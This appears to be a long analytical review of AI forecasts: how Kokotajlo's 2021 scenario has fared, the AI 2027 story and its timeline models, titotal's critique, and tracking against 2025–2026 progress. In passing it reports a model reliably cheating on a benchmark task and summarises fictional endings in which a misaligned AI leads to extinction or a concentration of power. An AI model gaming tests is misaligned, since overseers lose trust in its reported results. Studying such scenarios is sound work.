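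Kokotajlo scored higher than Asimov because he was right more often, although the predictions he got right were easier. Dividing average smartness by average correctness gives the average difficulty of the predictions that earned points, weighted by how right they were. This is about 2.4 for Kokotajlo, which lies between expert agreement and informed speculation, and about 3.0 for Asimov. Every prediction Spicer marked as clearly wrong had a difficulty of at least 3.

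### What the scores can show

The totals depend on how the grader divides the essay into predictions. Spicer counted the sentence "The hype is building" as a prediction about 2022, which a grader would be very unlikely to mark wrong after the release of ChatGPT. Another sentence makes four claims about the biggest models of 2023, covering their size, cost, training time and share of Nvidia's chip output. Some of these claims were much less accurate than others, so the totals also depend on whether a grader counts the sentence as one prediction or four.

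Spicer also used o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to extract the predictions. It produced 29, and he accepted 23 of them. It found two that he had missed, but it merged some claims that he considered separate and omitted others, including the essay's forecast that chains of thought would disappoint.

Spicer then had the model score the predictions for 2022 and 2023. Its correctness scores differed from his by an average of 0.75 on a 0-to-2 scale, and its difficulty scores differed by 0.83. He concluded that the model was much worse than a human grader. He is probably right, since the model had no web access and its training data ended in October 2023. But he measured its errors against his own scores, without a second human grader to show how much two careful people would disagree.

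There are signs that graders would disagree quite often. Spicer rated the forecast of fading hype as one of the two worst misses, but one commenter thought it was "completely on the money". Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, counts the forecast about chatbots discussing their feelings as correct, while Kokotajlo calls it partly right and partly wrong. Spicer's evidence for the compute forecast was also poor at first. He cited a model trained with less than a tenth of the compute Kokotajlo had predicted, and replaced it with a better example after a reader objected.

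Spicer changed several correctness scores after showing a draft to Eli Lifland, who was already working with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*. Lifland did not review every item and does not endorse every score. Nardo calls the grading independent, which is a fair description of Spicer's own judgment, but Lifland, one of the people who commented on the grading, had an interest in the result.

Hindsight probably affects the difficulty scores most. Spicer had to judge in 2025 how surprising each claim would have been in 2021, when he already knew which ones had come true. A forecast of popular chatbots can look obvious to someone who uses one every day, or prescient to someone who remembers how poor the early ones were. It would have been fairer to ask experts in 2021 how likely each claim was, but that is no longer possible.

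The way the essay was chosen for grading is also a problem. For the earlier study, Holden Karnofsky asked Arb to look at Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He explains in *The track record of futurists seems fine* that he wanted thoughtful people who were clearly not chosen for being famously right. The 2021 essay, by contrast, already had a good reputation when Spicer graded it. If dozens of people had written similar scenarios in 2021, one of them would probably look impressive by now even if none of the writers had special skill, and readers would hear mostly about that one.

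Kokotajlo has challenged his critics to show a better scenario of their own from 2021. The challenge has some force, because few people wrote anything so specific and he therefore cannot have been just the luckiest of many. But a good score means more when compared with other people's scores, and Spicer had only Asimov's for comparison. Spicer suggested grading more forecasters by the same rules.

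Arb's work also gives an idea of what a more thorough grading would involve. According to Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, Arb spent about eight weeks on the study, hired contractors to score hundreds of predictions, and offered readers $5 for each data cell it changed because of their corrections. *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* describes a separate review by the writer Dan Luu, who still disagreed with Arb and Karnofsky and judged futurists' overall record to be quite bad.

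Spicer's numbers show only six or seven clear failures among 35 items in the first three years, which is good for a story this detailed. The second decimal place of the averages means very little.

### Verdicts from bloggers, magazines and newspapers

Scott Alexander praised the essay most enthusiastically, writing "He got it all right" on Astral Codex Ten when he introduced *AI 2027* in April 2025. He made exceptions for the chip export controls and AI's success at Diplomacy, which both came in 2022, and for a predicted wave of propaganda that never arrived. He added that the period from mid-2025 was still to come. He did not mention the chip factories or the fading hype.

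Alexander had clearly read the essay closely enough to check dates, but he wrote that it came two years before ChatGPT, when the gap was about sixteen months. He was a part-time volunteer on *AI 2027*, helping with writing and publicity, so he had a reason to present its lead author's record favourably.

Alexander's description of 2021 still helps in judging how hard the forecasts were. He wrote that hardly anyone except researchers and hobbyists had talked to an AI, and that even with a lot of effort, people could get the models to do single-digit sums correctly only a little more than half the time. He thought a reader who missed the essay's date could mistake it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years.

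Collier reached a similar verdict in Asterisk in 2026, calling the predictions "frighteningly accurate". Her check was more thorough than Alexander's, and she covered 2025 and early 2026, which Spicer could not. She did not give scores, and much of her evidence came from a conversation with Kokotajlo, but she raised misses that Alexander had left out. She took no pleasure in her conclusion; she describes herself as a "sensible moderate" by instinct and finds parts of *AI 2027* implausible. Working from the same facts about the chip controls, Alexander had listed them as an error, while she counted them as something Kokotajlo saw coming but misdated.

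The newspaper and magazine profiles were much less specific. Kevin Roose visited the AI Futures Project for a New York Times column about *AI 2027*, which Malaysia's The Star ran as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He wrote of Kokotajlo that "a number of his predictions proved prescient" but named none of them. He was sceptical about *AI 2027*, and doubted that AIs with superhuman coding skills would automatically pick up the other abilities needed for general intelligence.

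Joshua Rothman wrote in the New Yorker in May 2025 that much of what Kokotajlo predicted "had come to pass before the titular year." In the passage The Living Library reproduces, he gives no examples and turns next to Kokotajlo's fear of a point of no return in 2027 or sooner. Both journalists were writing about Kokotajlo's current forecasts and used the essay to explain why readers should listen to him. Their remarks are evidence of his reputation, but they add little to what Spicer and Collier found.

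Similar praise appears elsewhere. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, that the essay had proved "remarkably accurate given the difficulty level of such predictions." The AI Futures Project says on its website that the essay "held up well". In a footnote to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues call it a "lower-effort" exercise that got many things right, among them chatbots, chain of thought and inference scaling, which means letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A video from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also covers AI risk, lists nearly the same successes. These compliments are not all separate checks of the essay's accuracy.

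### Whether insiders already expected it

After *AI 2027* came out, a LessWrong commenter wrote that he found the 2021 essay surprisingly prescient, including about what language models would fail at, and that he could not have come close to it himself. *AI 2027* seemed ordinary to him, like the standard view among people who follow AI closely. But he wondered whether the earlier essay impressed him more because he had barely known how deep learning worked in 2021. A well-informed reader at the time might have found it just as ordinary.

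He asked Kokotajlo whether his advantage came from unusually good judgment, or from looking at the right subject before other people did and making fairly basic extrapolations. The answer affects how much to trust the later forecasts, because many more people now watch AI closely and an advantage that came only from paying attention would have shrunk.

Kokotajlo largely agreed about the facts. He remembered that insiders had found the predictions less wild than outsiders did, and that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him the essay seemed about right. He guessed that two thirds of the difference the commenter noticed came from the commenter's having learned more about AI, and one third from *AI 2027* being more cautious, because it had several authors, more reviewers and less room for odd subplots. On the source of his advantage, he thought that noticing the right things early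 and extrapolating simply was the best way to make good predictions.

Other evidence fits this account, including the low difficulty of the predictions that earned points in Spicer's grading. Kokotajlo told Collier that he forecast model size by extrapolating trends in work by people such as Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had studied when advanced AI might become affordable. *What 2026 looks like* says his estimate of falling training costs is basically hers, with somewhat faster progress. However, the claim that insiders agreed rests on Kokotajlo's memory of private remarks, and calling a finished story "about right" is easier than writing it.

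If the essay mostly expressed what a small, well-informed group believed, its success is a reason to trust that group, including Kokotajlo, but weaker evidence that he forecasts better than its other members. Knowledge of the field still seems to have been an advantage years after ChatGPT drew wide attention to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

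Insiders' agreement with the essay also makes it harder to use as evidence for early AGI dates. Evidence favours one view over another only if the two views lead to different expectations. If readers with much later dates also found the story reasonable, as Kokotajlo believes many did, its accuracy up to 2026 does not favour his dates over theirs. He may be right that they missed where the story was heading, but that argument is about what happens after 2026, and the essay's success so far cannot settle it.

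### What the essay implies for *AI 2027*

Collier, whose doubts are mainly about the second half of *AI 2027*, asked Kokotajlo how much it should move her towards believing him that the 2021 essay had turned out "pretty right". "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he said.

Kokotajlo said *AI 2027* might do better than the essay because it looks less far ahead, but might do worse because it covers more technological change. The last big step in the essay is the arrival of agents. *AI 2027* goes on to large organisations of agents, models that keep learning while in use, completely new architectures, and an intelligence explosion in which AI speeds up its own development. He thinks the number of such transitions is probably a better guide to difficulty than the number of years.

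He had said much the same to the LessWrong commenter. The essay extended fairly ordinary trends and asked how they would affect society. *AI 2027* does this for about two years and then describes developments for which nobody has a trend to extend. He said it felt more speculative to him than the essay had when he wrote it, and that it would be a huge achievement if it looked as accurate in 2029 as the essay did in 2025.

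This is a reasonable answer, and it suggests that readers should trust the early part of *AI 2027* more than the later part. The essay is fairly good evidence for the early part, which uses the same method on the same kind of material. It is much weaker evidence for the later part, because neither Kokotajlo nor anyone else has a record of forecasting intelligence explosions.

Collier objected that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Kokotajlo agreed that an unlikely claim needs more support and that each layer of speculation makes a story less probable, but he said people are bad at judging what is unlikely. For example, some economists rule out growth above 10% a year because it has never happened. He argued that economists who reasoned this way two hundred years ago would have ruled out the Industrial Revolution. He also pointed out that growth rates have risen over history,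 and that rabbits and grass show that complicated physical things can reproduce in weeks. Collier replied that at almost any moment in history, people would have been right to predict that they would not live through an industrial revolution.

He suggested that readers could make better use of the essay by imagining how strange it would have seemed to them in 2021 and comparing that with how strange *AI 2027* seems now. Someone who would have dismissed the essay has learned that their sense of the absurd is unreliable on this subject. The comparison is less informative for someone who would have found the essay plausible, as the insiders apparently did.

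Both of them thought that people with bold views about AI had done better over the past decade than moderates had. Kokotajlo's example was Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who in the 2000s was already predicting AGI in the late 2020s. Kokotajlo conceded that some people had been too bullish, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but thought they were far outnumbered by those who had dismissed AGI as science fiction. Such examples are easy to pick after the fact, and Legg's forecast is about the arrival of AGI, which is still in dispute.

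Nardo accepts that the essay's technical forecasts were good but doubts that the skill behind them will carry over to future forecasts. The "alpha" in her title is an investor's term for an advantage over the market. Forecasters such as Kokotajlo gained theirs by taking graphs of steady exponential progress seriously when the implications sounded like science fiction. Nardo argues that the course of AI now depends increasingly on politics, the economy and culture, which the essay forecast badly. Graphs cannot show whether the United States and China will negotiate, how the public will react to an AI accident, or whether a crisis over Taiwan will cut off the supply of chips.

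Nardo also thinks the forecasts have become less precise, since the essay described a single future and the later work spreads its probability widely. This objection is less convincing, because Kokotajlo already had a probability distribution for AGI in 2021, with a median of about 2029, and *AI 2027* is also a detailed story. The objection about politics is stronger, especially for forecasts of how governments will respond when an AI company can automate its own research, because those depend on the things Kokotajlo has forecast worst. The timing of that automation depends mainly on technology, which he has forecast best, but the technical dates would also move if governments ordered a pause.

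## The forecasts behind AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. It tells a story in which AI becomes superintelligent around the end of 2027, accompanied by several research supplements. One supplement estimates when AI will be able to take over coding, and most of its median dates are later than the date in the story.

### The story

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In mid-2025 companies begin to advertise AI agents as personal assistants. The agents look impressive in hand-picked examples but often bungle their tasks, and few people use them. More specialised agents start to change the work of programmers and researchers. In late 2025 OpenBrain is building the largest data centres in the world. Its model Agent-1 takes 4 × 10^27 operations to train, about 200 times the figure the scenario gives for GPT-4.

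The agents improve gradually through 2026. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, which speeds up the company's own research. In the summary on Astral Codex Ten, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. China steals the leading American model, and the arms race leads both countries to cut corners on safety. (In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated that real progress was running at about 70–90% of the story's pace.)

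In their introduction to the project's later scenario, *AI 2040*, Rodriguez and Cox summarise the two endings as human extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power". The team wrote the "race" ending first and then added a more hopeful "slowdown" branch. In that branch, OpenBrain learns that its best model, Agent-4, is misaligned (its goals are not the ones its developers intended) and shuts it down, according to the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026).

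Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people, but still warn in the PDF edition that "much of this is guesswork".

### The authors' own dates

AI 2027 has AGI arrive in the single year its authors thought most likely. Their median forecasts were later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Lifland expected a superhuman coder in 2030, about a year before AGI.

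The story is set in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median when the team began the first draft in January 2024. He moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an early version of one of the models described below. By then the draft was nearly finished, and delaying every event by a year would have taken a lot of work.

*Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the AI 2027 website's original first footnote, in which the authors explained that their medians were "somewhat longer" than the story and that the story showed "something like our mode". But the footnote gave no dates, and the supplement listed medians for its own two authors and for a group of outside forecasters but not for Kokotajlo. Readers had to find the lead author's date elsewhere, so it is not surprising that many took it to be 2027.

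Kokotajlo has explained that the team worked on the scenario and the models in parallel, rather than deriving the scenario from the models, and mostly used the timeline model to check whether 2027 was plausible. The team put perhaps 5% as much effort into that model as into the scenario. An error in the model therefore weakens one argument for the scenario's dates without showing that the scenario is wrong.

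### What the timeline models forecast

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder for internal use. Nikola Jurkovic was at Harvard and worked part-time for METR. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also contributed estimates.

Under their definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent must finish AI research coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents do not have to decide which experiments are worth running.

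Both models assume that no war, pandemic or other catastrophe interrupts progress, and that neither governments nor the companies slow it down. Lifland and Jurkovic then used their judgment to adjust the results and produce their all-things-considered forecasts.

### The first model: extending the time horizon

The first model extends METR's trend until AI can handle tasks long enough for it to count as a superhuman coder. These are its main inputs, with 80% ranges in brackets.

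| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in early 2025, at 80% success | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon needed | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Time for the first doubling | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that doublings speed up | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that doublings keep a steady pace | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that doublings slow down | 10% | 10% |
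| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Lead of internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |
| Speed of algorithmic research with a superhuman coder | 8.5 times normal (2.5 to 40) | 5.5 times normal (2 to 20) |

The starting horizon is METR's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. The doubling time is a compromise between two trends in METR's data, which showed the horizon doubling about every 7 months since 2019 but every 3.5 months since the start of 2024.

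The two forecasters disagree most about the time horizon an AI would need to automate coding. Lifland thought that an AI able to do six-month projects in a real company could probably do it. He raised this to 10 years for METR's test tasks because those tasks give clearer feedback than real work, and because the people whose times METR used were not the very best programmers and did not know the code beforehand. Jurkovic noted that these people had a time horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI might outperform humans at many coding tasks long before it reached a horizon of years.

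The task lengths are in working time, with 2,000 hours to a year. Going from 15 minutes to Lifland's 10 years takes about 16 doublings, or about six years at a steady 4.5 months each. Reaching Jurkovic's 1.5 months takes about 10 doublings, or a little under four years. The model then adds the time needed to make the AI fast and cheap, and subtracts the lead internal models have over public ones.

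The last step accounts for AI speeding up its own development. The forecast assumed that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and that AI speeds up only the first half. If algorithmic research runs 8.5 times as fast, overall progress is 4.75 times as fast. The speed-up grows as AI approaches the superhuman coder, so each later month of progress takes less calendar time.

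A computer program repeats the calculation thousands of times, each time drawing different values from the ranges. With Lifland's inputs, the median arrival date was August 2027.

### Why the accelerating curve reaches infinity

In the runs where doublings speed up, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.65. The total time for *n* doublings is

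4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months, ten times the length of the first doubling. The horizon is infinite after 45 months because infinitely many doublings fit into that time.

| Doublings completed | Horizon | Time if doublings speed up | Time at a steady pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
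| 5 | 8 hours | 18 months | 23 months |
| 10 | 256 hours | 29 months | 45 months |
| 20 | about 130 years | 40 months | 90 months |
| 30 | about 134,000 years | 43 months | 135 months |
| No limit | infinite | 45 months | never |

The 45 months, counted from April 2025, end around the start of 2029, even without AI speeding up its own development. That date depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% rate, not on the horizon in 2025.

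The curve also makes the choice of required horizon much less important. At a steady pace, Lifland's 10 years comes more than two years after Jurkovic's 1.5 months. On the accelerating curve, the gap is about eight months, and even Lifland's upper figure of 1,200 years comes only about four months after his 10 years. This helps explain why the two forecasters got similar medians despite very different ideas of what a superhuman coder requires. The 10% rate, however, matters a great deal. The curve reaches infinity after 30 months at 15% and after 90 months at 5%.

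### The second model: benchmarks and gaps

The second model starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, such as making machine-learning code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks, leaving out one that a model could pass by luck and another on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. Human experts had a median score of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the best.

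Jurkovic and Lifland defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, assuming a ceiling of about 2, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026. They then set their own ranges for the saturation date. Jurkovic's ran from August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's from September 2025 to January 2031.

An AI that saturates RE-Bench would still lack many of the abilities an engineer at an AI company needs. The model treats these missing abilities as gaps that AI must cross one after another. Here are the median estimates for each gap, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

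| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks, up to about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large and complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the list missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
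| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The program draws a size for each gap, adds the sizes, and shortens the calendar time to allow for AI's help with research. It also assumes slower growth in the human research workforce from about 2028 and, if no superhuman coder has arrived, in computing power from 2029.

The third gap is an example of how little evidence the forecasters had. RE-Bench gives an AI a score whenever it asks for one, whereas most real projects do not. The FutureSearch forecasters noted that AI agents had checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. This is a good reason to expect AIs to have trouble without the scores, but the forecasters still had to guess how many months the trouble would last. FutureSearch guessed 18 and Jurkovic guessed 3.

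Lifland gave this model significantly more weight than the first because it represents the gaps explicitly instead of including them in a longer required horizon. These were the original forecasts for a superhuman coder, again with 80% ranges.

| Forecast of April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
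| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

All the forecasters' final dates were later than those from their models. Lifland thought the factors he had left out of his model were more likely to slow progress than to speed it up. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, the FutureSearch forecasters explain that they added about a year because governments might intervene, and AI companies might stumble or have other priorities.

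### Titotal's critique of the accelerating curve

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique of these models that was almost as long as the supplement. Titotal had read the program's code and rerun parts of it. Zvi wrote that everyone agreed it was a high-quality critique. Lifland checked a draft for factual errors and posted a first reply on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. The AI Futures Project published a much longer reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, in late 2025.

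Titotal mainly criticized the accelerating curve. Even with a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a required horizon of a trillion years, the curve could still give a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. Titotal accepted that a curve with this property might work as an approximation over a short period, but thought the reasons for choosing it were weak. The original program also used exactly 10% in every accelerating run, although this was one of its most influential numbers.

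One of those reasons was evidence against acceleration. The supplement cited the fact that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them as support for acceleration. But if a company held an old model back for seven months and a new one for only one, it finished training them six months further apart than the release dates suggest, so progress was slower than those dates imply. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed to drop the argument.

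The AI Futures Project admitted that its thinking in April had been "underdeveloped", but it defended the curve itself. Lifland now thinks he should have given acceleration more than 45%. His first argument, which comes from METR, is that an AI that can do every task a human expert can, however long, has an infinite time horizon by definition. If companies can build such an AI with a finite amount of computing power, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any steady doubling allows.

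Titotal found an infinite horizon unreasonable, since a human with enough time could accomplish almost anything. Lifland replied that the measure compares AI with people, so the AI only has to succeed often enough at tasks of every length that people can do, not solve every conceivable problem. He imagined human programmers working 100 times as fast as normal. Even if each attempt had only a 2% chance of success, 100 independent attempts would give them about an 87% chance overall, as long as they could tell when they had succeeded.

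This is a reasonable argument about where the curve ends, but it does not establish what happens between 15 minutes and 10 years, and that range determines the forecast. The horizon could double at a steady rate for most of that range and accelerate only near the end. Lifland accepts that this is conceivable but thinks an earlier, more gradual acceleration is more likely.

His second argument does apply to the middle of the curve. Long projects depend on planning, dividing up work, and noticing and correcting mistakes. A programmer uses these skills throughout a project, whether it lasts one year or two, so an AI that has learned them may have little extra difficulty with the second year. Short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge. On the other side, Titotal had noted that language models learn from examples, and that there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of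 short ones. Neither side had data that could settle the question.

Lifland thinks that anyone who lowers the starting horizon, as in the nanosecond example, should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the speed of doubling should depend on how capable the AI already is. This answers the example, but the forecast still depends on two uncertain numbers, the current doubling time and the rate of acceleration. Lifland tested the rate of acceleration by estimating how hard various jumps in horizon would be, without first working out what his answers implied. Comparing jumps measured in hours with jumps measured in weeks implied that each doubling would take 7% less time than the one before, while comparing weeks with years implied 30%. He chose 8% as the median for the model that replaced these two models in December 2025. Titotal's objection that the shape of the curve rests on intuition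 therefore still holds.

### The error in AI's contribution to research

Titotal also ran the program backwards. The results implied that a few years earlier, AI tools had made research slower than it would have been without AI, which contradicted the authors' own estimates.

Lifland traced this to a mistake in the code. At the start, AI makes algorithmic research about 1.1 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and his superhuman coder makes it 8.5 times as fast. For the halfway point, the program took the geometric mean, the square root of 1.1 × 8.5, which is 3.06. He had meant to apply the formula only to the extra speed, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5. That geometric mean is 0.87, and adding back the original 1 gives 1.87. The published program therefore greatly overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it became a superhuman coder.

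The correction moved the model's median later by about nine months. The error mattered so much because the forecast depended heavily on AI's help with research. Titotal found that removing this help from Lifland's version of the second model moved its median later by about four years.

Lifland and five other people connected with the project then estimated how much AI had helped at various times in the past. The corrected program's results match their estimates reasonably well. But these estimates were guesses too, so the comparison shows only that the program now matches what the team believes.

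Titotal also objected to the authors' label "exponential" for one set of runs, because even those runs have doublings that come faster and faster in calendar time once AI speeds up research. The authors added a note saying that the label applies before AI's contribution.

### The fit to past results

A forecasting method should give roughly the right answers about the past. Titotal extended the forecast's curves backwards, including the assumed speedup from AI's help with research, and compared them with METR's results for older models. The accelerating curve fitted those results badly, and the steady curve fitted them only loosely.

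The AI Futures Project blames the same coding error for much of this. After the correction, the accelerating curve fits much better and the steady one fits the earliest results worse. Lifland attributes the improvement largely to luck, since he had not tested the fit before publication. He also gives the comparison limited weight because METR's trend combines three different sets of tasks and has few data points.

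That is fair, but it also limits how much past data can support the forecast. Titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the same 11 points, and both fit almost equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months by then. Titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible-sounding story behind it, and their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. The authors liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have been "very at home on our own blog".

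The second model had a similar problem with RE-Bench. The early part of an S-shaped curve provides very little information about its ceiling, so the authors had to estimate one. They reported that changing the ceiling made little difference, but they had tried only values well above 1.5, the score needed to saturate the benchmark. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never have reached that score. Lifland still thinks the estimate was reasonable, because METR and the human scores gave some idea of what was achievable.

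Titotal also noticed that the program used the date ranges each forecaster had entered, not the fitted curve. Titotal at first wrote that the authors had not disclosed these ranges, then withdrew the charge because one of their tables listed them. Lifland agreed that the explanation had been unclear. He also mostly accepted that the benchmark step had no real purpose, and left it out of the next model.

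The same model had other faults. Lifland had estimated the gap for complex code by assuming that the horizon was doubling every three months, but in the accelerating runs it would have been doubling much faster by then. He said that this objection "might be true". He also published a correction to his estimate of the time needed to make the AI faster and cheaper. He had used a median of 6.9 months, but a better calculation gave about 8 months from one dataset and almost two years from another.

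### A graph that did not come from the model

The website had a graph of time horizons rising steeply towards March 2027. Titotal suspected that neither model had produced it, and Lifland confirmed this. He had meant to use a real run of the program but ran out of time, so he drew a simplified curve on which each doubling was 15% easier than the last. A coding error gave the curve the wrong shape, and one data point showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15.

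This mattered because Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander had both publicly compared new AI models with the graph. Alexander wrote that OpenAI's latest results seemed to support the prediction, and Kokotajlo wrote that they looked consistent with it, though it was "way too early to call".

The AI Futures Project apologised for the graph but thinks titotal exaggerated its importance. The curve on the website was higher during 2025 than a typical run of the model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. If the graph had shown a real run, the new results would have looked even more favourable to early dates. This is a good defence against the suspicion that the team chose a flattering curve. But a few months of results could show only that horizons were growing quickly, not that the growth would keep accelerating, which was the disputed prediction. The team concedes that the evidence was mostly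 about speed.

Titotal's broader complaint was that the graphs and published code made guesses look like rigorous research. The authors reply that they never claimed the certainty of physics and that they called the scenario a "best guess" on the front page. They also added a notice to the supplement saying that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgment. This addresses the complaint for later readers, but they added it about eight months after publication, when most of the audience had already seen the scenario.

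### How far the corrections moved the dates

Another reader, Peter Johnson, had found problems before titotal did. Lifland changed the models in May 2025 in response to Johnson's comments, though he did not announce the changes at the time. The most important change allowed for diminishing returns in research, so that each further step of progress takes more effort than the last. That change alone moved the first model's median by 13 months and the second's by 8. The May version also let acceleration begin partway through a run, with a higher chance at longer horizons, and varied the rate at which doublings speed up.

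These are the medians for a superhuman coder with Lifland's inputs.

| Version | Time horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| May 2025 | February 2029 | March 2030 |
| After the later correction | November 2029 | not published |

The first model's forecast moved 27 months in all, and about 18 of those came from the May changes. Its estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The project had offered rewards for finding mistakes, and it paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

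Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote in a comment that the critique would not significantly move their overall medians. Lifland later edited the comment to say that it might. In July he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, and the AI Futures Project lists the corrections to the model among his reasons.

A shift of more than two years is large when the original forecast was less than two and a half years away. It should lower confidence in the original figures, especially since no pre-publication reviewer had raised titotal's main points. Still, the corrected medians of late 2029 and 2030 are close to Lifland's own April estimate of 2030. He had added time partly in case the models were wrong, and they were wrong in the direction he expected.

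### Whether anyone should rely on such a model

A more general doubt about the second model remained after the code was corrected. In *Comments on AI 2027*, a critic argues that lists of gaps have a poor record in AI because people are bad at judging which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. The reply quoted there partly agrees, since people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, but adds that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real coding work. The models included an allowance for missing gaps, which Lifland put at 5.5 months and FutureSearch at 14.7, though neither had much basis for the estimate.

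Titotal concluded that people should not base major life decisions on such a poorly supported model, and should prefer plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project agrees about robust plans but answers that nobody can avoid having a view on when AGI will arrive. Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over decades. He argues that a person who ignores AI when making that choice is in effect assuming that AGI is far away. He would rather use a flawed model and adjust it than rely on intuition alone.

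*The practical value of flawed models*, by another LessWrong writer, sides with the AI 2027 forecasters. It argues that titotal targeted the few people who may be overreacting to AI, when the great majority are doing almost nothing to prepare. That may be true, but it supports taking early AGI seriously in general and does not make the model's specific dates more reliable.

The dispute over the curve matters more for some decisions than for others. In their first reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo said that someone who completely rejected built-in acceleration but accepted the rest of the May version would still get a more than 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. They gave that figure before correcting the nine-month error, so the right number is probably lower. A chance of that size could still justify some preparation, but it would be a poor reason to expect the story's dates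 to be right.

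## AI 2027 measured against 2025 and 2026

*AI 2027* contains numerical predictions for specific dates, so readers can check its story as well as the models behind it. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on those measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. They raised the estimate to about 75% in a note added in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%.

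### How the pace multiplier works

For each prediction, the graders divide the time the scenario takes to reach some value, counting from April 2025, by the time the real world took. The result is the pace multiplier.

Company valuations, for example, rose more slowly than *AI 2027* projected. In the scenario, they reach $500 billion in June 2025, between two and three months into the story. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out and reached $500 billion in October, about six months later. Lifland later calculated that valuations had grown at 44% of the scenario's pace, which is about 2.6 months divided by 6.

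A prediction that has not come true yet can still be scored. The grader takes the latest real value and finds when the scenario reached it. If the scenario reached it three months in and nine months have actually passed, progress is running at one third of the scenario's pace.

The February grading used data up to the end of 2025, so it left out Claude Opus 4.6, which impressed Kokotajlo a few weeks later. The AI Futures Project doubted that newer models would have changed the result much.

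### Which average to use

The February grading covered 15 numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the scores within each category, such as compute or revenue, then combined the categories. This gave 58–66%, depending on whether they used means or medians. The 15 individual scores had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The two approaches differ so much because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, where progress was mostly on schedule. Compute makes up almost half of a direct average. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the category approach because they are mainly uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of compute, which other measures track more directly.

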